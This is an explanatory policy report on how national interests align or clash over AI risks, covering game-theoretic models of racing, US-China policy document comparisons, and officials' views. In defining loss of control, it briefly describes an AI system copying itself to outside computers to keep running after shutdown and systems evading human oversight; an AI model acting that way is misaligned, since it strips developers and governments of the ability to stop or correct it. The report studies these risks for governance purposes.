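# Where countries' interests converge and conflict on AI risks, by type of risk

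## Which AI risks, which countries, and what it means to share an interest

Artificial intelligence creates risks that cross national borders, and since 2023 governments have met repeatedly to discuss handling some of them together. How far they can cooperate depends on whether they want the same outcome, which varies with the risk. Every government has a reason to stop a terrorist from using an AI model to help make and release a contagious pathogen, because people would fall ill in every country, whoever built the model. But if a Chinese chipmaker takes customers from an American one, China gains the income that the United States loses, so only the United States has a reason to prevent it.

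Many of the hard cases fall between these. For instance, an AI system that escapes its developers' control might harm everyone, but a country that slows its AI development to prevent this may fall behind one that does not.

### Four kinds of risk

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways their developers or governments cannot stop or correct. For example, a system might copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. Non-state misuse is when terrorists, criminals or individuals use AI to cause deliberate harm, such as when someone with no training in biology gets a model's help in growing a dangerous virus. Hostile state use is a government's use of AI against others in war, espionage or cyberattacks. An intelligence service might, for instance, use a model to search a rival's power grid for security flaws. Economic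 competition is the contest between countries for markets, investment and technological leadership, and the chip sale is an example. In all four areas, governments worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Official lists divide AI risks differently. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, published before the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, named misuse and loss of control as the focus. The summit itself had four roundtables on risk, covering misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Their conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). None of the roundtables was about what states do to each other. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noticed this gap in CSIS's *UK AI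 Summit Debrief Part 1*. He said the cybersecurity discussion seemed to keep to non-state attackers, although China was a major worry for many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington. He thought the hosts could hardly let the day turn into an argument between rivals after going to some trouble to invite China. He expected countries to agree fairly easily on biological weapons, but expected their interests on state cyber threats to "diverge dramatically".

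The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, and malicious use covers both criminal groups and state-associated hackers. Grouping criminals with state hackers makes sense for engineers, who can make a model harder to abuse without knowing who will try. It is less helpful for working out what governments want, because few governments want a criminal gang to succeed (though some tolerate gangs that rob only foreigners), whereas a state's hackers work for it.

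*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has a longer list of 24 kinds of AI risk, which 272 experts rated. One is competition itself, in which developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance that this leads to catastrophe within five years at 16.6% on average. Catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This risk differs from that of losing a market because haste makes accidents and loss of control more likely, and those can hurt the winner too.

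The categories also overlap where a state's hostile use of AI could lead to loss of control. For example, *AI Governance*, Dafoe's survey of the field, describes militaries that feel pressed to deploy powerful but unreliable AI in a cyber conflict, where waiting for human approval would be too slow.

### What counts as an interest

A government has an interest in preventing a risk that threatens something it values, such as lives, security, income or its own hold on power. Two governments share that interest when both would be better off without the risk, even if they disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

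A government can be wrong about what it stands to lose. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that decision makers act on "the vulnerability they feel", which may differ from the facts. One of his examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building, but he left out the case in which neither did. A government that does not believe AI can escape human control will likewise see little to bargain over, whatever the true danger.

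The people inside and around a government may also have interests that differ from the government's and from each other's. Dafoe mentions the American effort to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which meant blocking exports by ASML, a Dutch company. Washington wanted China to stay dependent on foreign suppliers, while ASML had an interest in selling its machines. Security agencies, trade ministries and AI companies can split in the same way, so "the American interest" or "the Chinese interest" is often shorthand for the position of whichever group prevailed most recently. Elections reopen these disputes, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of cooperation and disrupt the safety policies they inherit.

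### Costs that fall abroad, and two games

The governments at Bletchley declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", a line that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) quotes at its opening. The more exact idea from economics is a cross-border externality, which is a harm or benefit that one country's choices bring to others and that it has no reason of its own to consider. Suppose a safety test costs a country $10 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm worldwide, $8 million of it at home. The test would leave the world $90 million better off but the country $2 million worse off, so the country skips it. Dafoe advises starting any question of AI governance by asking what the externalities are and whether some institution covers everyone they affect.

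The loss of the chip market is also a cross-border harm. But another country gains from it, so preventing the loss creates no surplus for the two countries to share.

Even where there is a surplus, countries may fail to collect it. Two simple games show why. In both, countries A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

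| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races either way, and B does too for the same reason. Each ends up with 2, when both could have had 3. The same result follows from any payoffs in which the temptation to race alone (T) is worth more than the reward for mutual restraint (R), which is worth more than the penalty for mutual racing (P), which is worth more than holding back alone (S). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes this as T > R > P > S. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes AI policy in roughly this way, with countries wanting others to restrict dangerous capabilities while keeping their own advantages.

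The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, swaps the 3s and the 4s:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now everyone's first choice. This game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts but lose it if one runs after a rabbit. A should still race if it expects B to race, because 2 beats 1, so A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If the numbers measure how much A values each outcome as well as how it ranks them, and p is the probability that B restrains itself, then restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore better for A when p is above one half.

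Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited drives these situations more than anything else, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1. A would then hold back only if it were more than five-sixths sure that B would too, even though it values mutual restraint as much as before. Anything that makes betrayal easier to survive or foresee makes cooperation more likely. Jervis added that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is also more likely if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, since each can then make its restraint depend on the other's.

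Good information about the other side may be enough to resolve a trust dilemma, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because A races even when it is certain that B will not. Only changing the payoffs helps there. Much of the disagreement about AI between the United States and China is about which table fits which risk. Researchers have also built more elaborate models of an AI race from these two.

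### Gains measured against a rival

So far A has cared only about its own score, or its absolute gains. States often care about relative gains as well, meaning what they get compared with a rival. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist quoted in the Open University's teaching material on international politics, held that even large gains for both sides will not bring them to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. AI gives states reason for this fear. Dafoe classes it as a general purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, which could in principle leave everyone better off. But the countries that harness such a technology best also gain in relative wealth and power.

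The worry can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the underlying facts. Suppose each country subtracts from its own payoff a fraction w of its rival's. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4w to A, and racing while B holds back is worth 3 − w. Once w passes one third, A does better by racing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If w reaches 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth zero, so the countries have nothing to bargain over.

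How heavily states weigh a rival's gains is therefore a large part of the question, and it may differ from risk to risk. It is hard to see what advantage China would get over the United States from both countries being free of a pandemic, whereas an agreement to share advanced chips could give it one. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* finds that concern about relative gains does impede cooperation between two states. This concern matters less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when more states take part, because a state that turns down a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept one.

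### Weakest links, sums and best efforts

Whether one careless country can undo the work of all the rest depends on how countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave the standard way to think about this. The protection that everyone enjoys may be the sum of all countries' efforts, the smallest effort (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot).

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an economics commentary in Resources, gives examples of three ways a global public good can depend on countries' efforts. Climate change depends on total emissions, so countries' efforts add up. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, the disease would have survived despite success everywhere else. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful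 attempt by anyone.

These rules lead to different games. Suppose an act of care takes 3 points from the country that does it and gives 2 points to each of two countries, with efforts adding up. A country that acts alone ends up at −1, both end up at 1 if both act, and a country that leaves it to the other gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose care takes 1 point from each country that acts and gives each country 3, but only if both act. Each will act if it expects the other to, and not otherwise, so this is a trust dilemma. If the points are the same but one country's effort is enough for both, either would act alone, and they will argue only about who does. But if acting takes 4 points, neither will act, although it would bring the two countries 6 points in total. Best-shot problems are easy only when, as with the asteroid, the benefit to a single country outweighs everything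 it gives up by acting alone.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply all three rules to AI. Unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, which is a weakest-link problem. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended, would be a best shot. Common standards for safety testing need contributions from many countries, partly to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which developers move to wherever the rules are weakest.

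A single risk can follow more than one rule. With loss of control, the least careful frontier developer may determine whether the accident happens, while the best research group determines whether anyone knows how to prevent it. Any method that group finds helps only if the least careful developer adopts it. All three rules rest on the assumption that everybody wants the protection. This is often false for hostile state use, because a government planning to attack another country does not want that country to have better defences.

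### The countries

The United States and China matter most because they are home to the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China). Few other countries can join them soon, because developing a leading system from scratch takes data, specialists and computing power that Bengio and colleagues estimate cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The European Union matters mainly as a regulator. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells in its market, which gives it some influence over models built elsewhere. Most of the remaining countries mainly use AI that others make. In some of them, more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. These countries can do little about how American or Chinese companies train their models. Yet, as Blomquist and colleagues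 point out, most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries while the consequences reach everyone.

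## The view that countries share the catastrophic risks and compete on the rest

One view is that every government would lose from an AI catastrophe, so rivals can work together to prevent one while they continue to compete over chips, markets and military strength.

Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues for this view in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He writes that terrorists could use AI against either country, and that military AI systems could set off a war by accident. In the longer term, he warns, a powerful system with aims its creators never intended could threaten "grievous harm to humanity". He wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate about these dangers "even as each strives for the lead in the AI race". Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think it obvious that the two countries share an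 interest in "the continued survival of the human race".

On this view, governments that disagree about democracy or trade can still both want to stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, and they don't have to settle those disagreements first. Brundage and Werner even saw an opening in President Trump's lack of attachment to a liberal international order, since disputes over issues such as human rights had long strained relations with Beijing. They noted that Trump's first-term deals had rested more on shared interests than on shared values.

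They also point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries and manoeuvred for military advantage. The two countries still signed arms control agreements, set up crisis hotlines and supported an international effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

There is a small precedent involving AI. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan says this took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk and agreeing would also mean breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere. He concludes that the two countries can manage risks while they compete. But neither government had shown any wish to let AI decide when to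 use its nuclear weapons, so the statement is weak evidence that they would make agreements that require them to give something up.

Sullivan also explains why AI is harder to handle than nuclear arms. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model can advance medical research and help to kill people, whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear. In the United States, many private companies build the systems, so more parties have to be involved. Experts disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread, like earlier technologies, or will far exceed human abilities within a few years. But one difference he lists may make diplomacy easier, because arms control dealt mainly with states threatening each other, while terrorists and runaway AI systems threaten both sides.

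### What the United States and China say at home

If this view is right, American and Chinese institutions should worry about the same catastrophes even when they are not addressing each other. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which researchers fluent in both languages read in the original. The documents included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes its priorities to a domestic audience.

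The researchers read the documents line by line and tagged passages by the risk or kind of rule they discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two of them then graded each topic independently and discussed their disagreements. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding a topic in the same way, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

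| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
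| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as chips and data; liability; pilot schemes |

The two risks with strong overlap concern whether AI products work properly and whether users know what they are dealing with. Most of the catastrophic risks fall under dangerous capabilities, where the overlap was only moderate.

China and the United States were closest on chemical and biological weapons, but even there they approached the subject differently. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft. CAICT, a think tank linked to the Chinese government, tested models for hazardous chemicals as a matter of "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas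 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much easier a model makes it to build a weapon than the internet already does.

The gap was wider on other dangers. American companies worried about AI that could persuade people on a large scale. The Chinese documents barely recognised this risk, although Chinese regulators had long watched for algorithms that might mobilise the public. Both sides raised concerns about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but Americans discussed this far more.

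These results are some evidence against the view that countries agree mainly on catastrophic risks. They fit better with the recommendation in *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, to start with fields such as agriculture and education because cooperation there raises few security concerns. Rivals may find it easiest to agree when little is at stake.

But the study measured how similarly the documents describe AI, which is only loosely related to what governments want. Two countries can describe a danger in the same words while each plans to use it against the other. Both, for instance, want to prevent the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, yet each may see the other as the most likely thief. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed that government talks focus on theft by non-state hackers, whom both fear. They would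 leave reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies, which would not discuss national security.

The documents are also dated. The team collected them in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that the topics with the most common ground are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

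### Which rules need to be international

Even when countries fear the same thing, each may be able to deal with it at home. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to tell when that is not enough. They take nine policy areas and ask how far each of four factors gives governments a reason to regulate together:

1. **Cross-border externalities.** Left alone, each country does too little about costs that fall abroad.
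2. **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies can leave for places with looser rules.
3. **Uneven governance capacity.** Some governments lack the expertise or staff to regulate the activity by themselves.
4. **Interoperability.** National rules that do not fit together split markets or make safeguards work less well.

These reasons have to outweigh the drawbacks of acting together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses the same four problems, notes that coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations.

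Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international governance in five areas: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (records of where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, recommends in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, leaving these four to national governments or giving them lighter international governance.

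Oversight of compute providers, the cloud companies that rent out the chips used to train AI models, shows how the factors work. For example, a government could require these companies to check who their large customers are and report suspicious training runs.

The externality arises because a customer could rent chips in one country and use the resulting model to attack people in another. The first country earns the rental income and the second suffers the damage, so the first has too little reason to check how the chips are used. Arbitrage is a problem because customers can rent elsewhere if one country tightens its rules. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives this as a reason for the United States to involve other countries, because regulating alone could push customers towards less regulated places and weaken the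 US technological lead.

Capacity matters because a country may host a large data centre but have no officials who can tell a dangerous training run from ordinary business. Interoperability matters because a developer could split its work between providers in two countries, leaving neither government with a full record of it. Privacy laws may also stop providers from giving every government the same information. *AI Governance Day*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists differing data protection rules among the problems that international cooperation has to solve. All four factors therefore favour regulating together.

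For content provenance, interoperability probably matters most. A label that a Chinese app attaches to a generated video is of little use if an American platform cannot read it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) therefore proposes that existing standards organisations make labelling technologies compatible and that countries share databases for tracing content.

The case for international cooperation on bias is mixed. If a Brazilian employer uses a biased hiring model, most of the people it harms are Brazilian, and Brazil can regulate the employer wherever the developer is based. Countries also differ on what they consider unfair. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, has acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. Some governments would still benefit from outside expertise.

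Chip distribution is the exception, because who gets advanced chips clearly matters across borders. It probably scored lower because countries want opposite things. The United States restricts China's access to the best chips, and a common regime would have to settle who may have them.

A high score means that countries would gain from common rules, but they may not be ready to accept them. Matching the five high-scoring areas with the nearest topics in the study of American and Chinese documents gives a rough idea of the gap between benefit and readiness.

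| Area with strong benefits in Dennis and colleagues | Nearest topic in Siddiqui and colleagues | US-China overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Controls on inputs | Weak |
| Content provenance | Watermarking | Moderate |
| Model evaluations | Model evaluations | Moderate |
| Incident monitoring | Information disclosure | Weak |
| Risk management protocols | Risk assessments | Weak |

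The matches are loose, but the two countries' documents did not agree strongly in any of the five areas. The framework also has no factor for relative gains. Oversight of compute providers scores well because it would make everyone safer, but it might require a country to tell a rival how much computing power it has and what that power is for. Governments that care about their lead could reject it for that reason alone.

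### The claim that the major powers are converging

Governments have written many more rules since 2024. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), from a think tank in Mumbai, presents these as a sign that the major powers now agree about the worst dangers. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), an announcement by a foundation that co-hosted the launch in Geneva in July, the study covers the United States, China and the EU, along with countries such as India, Brazil and South Korea. It finds growing attention to four extreme risks:

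- offensive cyber capabilities
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale manipulation of information
- irreversible loss of human control over AI

The group proposes a global compact with shared definitions of these risks and minimum safeguards against them, but does not ask for identical laws. It argues that a single regulatory failure in one country could affect all the others, which is the weakest-link problem again.

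The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, another of the hosts, published an article that sets out the evidence, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). It begins with how governments decide which models need extra scrutiny. South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ calculations in training as a reference point, alongside a model's capabilities and effects on society. TC260 has a special tier for advanced systems near the same level, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group thinks countries could agree on a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, to be reviewed as algorithms improve.

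GCSP finds the strongest agreement on testing models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new frontier model before its release. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before release. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scrutinises a model more closely as its capabilities pass set levels, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable models.

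The third area is incident reporting. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control. New York gives developers about 72 hours to notify the authorities, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

This shows that similar ideas have spread among regulators, but many of the measures are not binding. Among the examples of pre-release testing, only the EU's is legislation. Trump's scheme is voluntary, and his order rejects mandatory licensing. The Shanghai framework is a laboratory's policy, and the Abu Dhabi framework is a company's. In the US, the compute threshold comes from a discussion draft and the reporting rules come from two states.

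National rules are also easy to withdraw. Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which lapsed when Trump rescinded the order. Other countries had no claim against the United States when that happened, though they might have had one under a treaty.

Even a firm national law is weak evidence of what a government would give up in exchange for restraint by others. The safety test described earlier prevents $100 million of harm worldwide, $8 million of it at home. A purely self-interested country will run the test if it costs less than $8 million and skip it if it costs $10 million. If many countries adopt the cheaper test, that shows that each finds it worthwhile on its own. Getting them to run the $10 million test would take an agreement, and similar national rules don't show whether governments would sign one. Governments may even use rules to compete. Lancieri's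 *AI regulation* describes how countries and companies can use regulation strategically to protect their own interests.

The four risks are also less alike than the list suggests. States themselves carry out cyberattacks and influence campaigns, so a government may fear these from others but want to keep the ability to carry them out itself. "Manipulation" could mean foreign propaganda to an American official and domestic dissent to a Chinese one. The group's proposed compact seems to allow for these differences. According to ICT4Peace, the compact's minimum safeguards aim to prevent two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of control. But Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, has spoken of applying the compute threshold to all four risks.

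Still, China has made some progress on testing for extreme risks and on talks with the US since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents. In 2024, the closest thing to a Chinese test for dangerous capabilities was CAICT's check for hazardous chemicals, but by 2026 a leading Chinese laboratory had a framework for extreme risks. In May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. Neither is a binding agreement, but both make one easier to negotiate because the two sides would at least be discussing the same tests.

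The Strategic Foresight Group proposes "demand-side governance" as a partial answer to governments that will not bind themselves. Countries that build no frontier models can set conditions on the ones they buy and refuse to import models they consider dangerous. They can also use access to their markets, minerals and energy as leverage. This would work without an agreement between the United States and China, provided enough buyers held to the same conditions.

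### Between survival and abundance

Brundage and Werner accept that countries share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes and achieving the best ones. But they add that American and Chinese interests diverge on the outcomes in between, where relative gains and the distribution of power are at stake. Most decisions about AI affect both these outcomes and the chance of catastrophe, so a government cannot cooperate on one and compete on the other as if they were separate.

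Governments that all sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to slow down. Suppose that slowing down would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, but would also lower a country's chance of staying ahead by 20 points. If its government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the lead, the two effects cancel out. A government that thinks it would be a hundred times as bad should slow down, while one that doubts the danger should not.

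A single event can both help and hurt a country. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American AI companies, but also said Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's more efficient methods. Sharing safety work can also have both effects, since a technique shared to prevent accidents may help a rival build better systems. Brundage and Werner therefore reject a rule that countries should share all safety work and compete on all capabilities work.

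Brundage and Werner also worry that the competition itself could make a catastrophe more likely. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or even go to war. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the party's authority. They also suggest that the United States pay for some safety work that helps everyone, such as fixing flaws in open-source software, and that the two countries make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

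## The view that rivalry reaches every kind of risk

Other officials and analysts think countries compete even when a danger threatens them all. They accept that a pandemic or a runaway AI system would hurt everyone. But they expect advanced AI to make the leading country so powerful that governments will make gaining or keeping the lead their first priority, and will judge every safety proposal by which countries it slows down.

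### The argument for racing

The argument starts from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who believe in this possibility think a country would gain such a lead. They expect AI systems to first take over most of the work of AI research. Progress then speeds up, because human researchers no longer limit it, and even a small lead keeps growing. The leading country also uses its AI to develop weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear strike. It could then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself and shut down their AI programmes, which would make its position permanent.

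Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced Washington policy circles, thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, made a similar but less specific point in April, saying that past a certain point "it's very difficult to catch up", according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

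If this is right, a government deciding whether to slow down must compare two disasters. In the earlier example, slowing down cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points and the chance of staying ahead by 20. Suppose that losing the lead means permanent domination by a rival, and that the government considers this as bad as the catastrophe. Slowing down then raises the risk of domination by ten times as much as it lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the government will race even though it still fears the catastrophe.

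Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this reasoning but set it out carefully. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI agents at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. The case for racing to build it has four premises:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
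3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or probably will.

A country that accepts all four should avoid rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow developers in other countries. Advocates tell people who worry about accidents that slower development would also slow safety work, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may soon need them as research assistants. They add that it would delay benefits such as new cures.

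The fourth premise means that a country cannot count on its rival's restraint, and the second makes misplaced trust very harmful. A decisive advantage would also end the repeated dealings that Jervis thought helped rivals cooperate, because the cheated country would have no later chance to retaliate.

Governments that think this way will also treat safety measures as part of their rivalry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, gives an example. Researchers who feared that anyone might misuse advanced AI proposed controlling the computing power needed to build it. Around 2021 and 2022, attention shifted to misuse by China, and in October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips. The essay argues that this shift blocked progress on international safety rules, because such rules cannot work without the Chinese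 government and Chinese companies.

### What American officials say

Bessent has come close to saying that no other AI risk matters. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

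A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the administration flatly rejected the idea, citing the race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the same reason on CNN, saying "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026).

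Treasury Secretary Bessent's own remark about slowing down does not quite fit the claim that a pause would give China a permanent advantage. On 21 September, while explaining why the government would not shield the leading American AI labs from liability, he said that "they can slow down any time they want to", as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Perhaps he assumed that they wouldn't. The remark suggests that the administration objects more to ordering a slowdown than to the slowdown itself.

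Others have wanted the government to take a much more active role. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Companies also use the argument for matters far from catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed certain regulations, including some on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race.

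Some advocates of racing do want an agreement with China, but only after the United States has won. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was clear, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive tasks). In May 2026, when the two governments were discussing guardrails in Beijing, Bessent similarly said that China was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

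### What Chinese commentators say

Chinese commentators have described American calls for safety as a way of holding China back. Qi (2026) collected several such opinions in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article published in the state-run Global Times in the week after Amodei's essay. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

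Amodei wrote in his essay that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress by keeping chip controls and cracking down on distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request that China fall behind first and negotiate afterwards. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

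Anthropic has proposed a pause that would apply only if frontier developers in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. An equally wary analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the proposal as part of a safety narrative that the company has been building for years.

These writers may be right about American motives but wrong about the danger, since a company can profit from a true warning. They also don't draw Johnson's conclusion. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher whom Qi quotes, accuses Americans of zero-sum thinking and then asks the major economies to coordinate. In the same week Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI. The Chinese critics object that the United States has turned safety into a contest, while the Americans who want to race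 think safety policy has to accept that contest as a fact.

### Drexel's four domains

Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers the rivalry between the United States and China in four areas where AI raises deep moral questions. Drexel left economic competition to others. For each area, he rated how much the two countries can shape what happens and how likely they are to cooperate.

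| Domain | Examples | US-Chinese influence | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons; human judgement in war | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance; censorship; predictive policing | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering; selection of embryos | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in biology, cyber and nuclear systems; loss of control | Medium | Medium-low |

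Both countries think AI may decide who has the military advantage, so Drexel sees little room for agreement on its use in war. The two countries' influence is only medium because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. He wants the United States to keep its policy of appropriate human judgement in the use of force and defend it abroad.

He is most pessimistic about state power. China has invested heavily in AI for surveillance and control, with a captive market at home and growing sales abroad, while democracies have no comparable vision. Neither government has any incentive to cooperate on this. Both want to lead in bioethics, and he fears that they will lower ethical standards if they don't coordinate.

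Catastrophic risks get the highest rating, though only medium-low. Drexel thinks the American emphasis on these risks has backfired. Some developing countries fear that strict safety regimes would keep them from using AI fully, and China has encouraged this fear to win them over. He thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of danger, and suggests that spreading American AI more widely than Chinese AI may do more good than a limited agreement.

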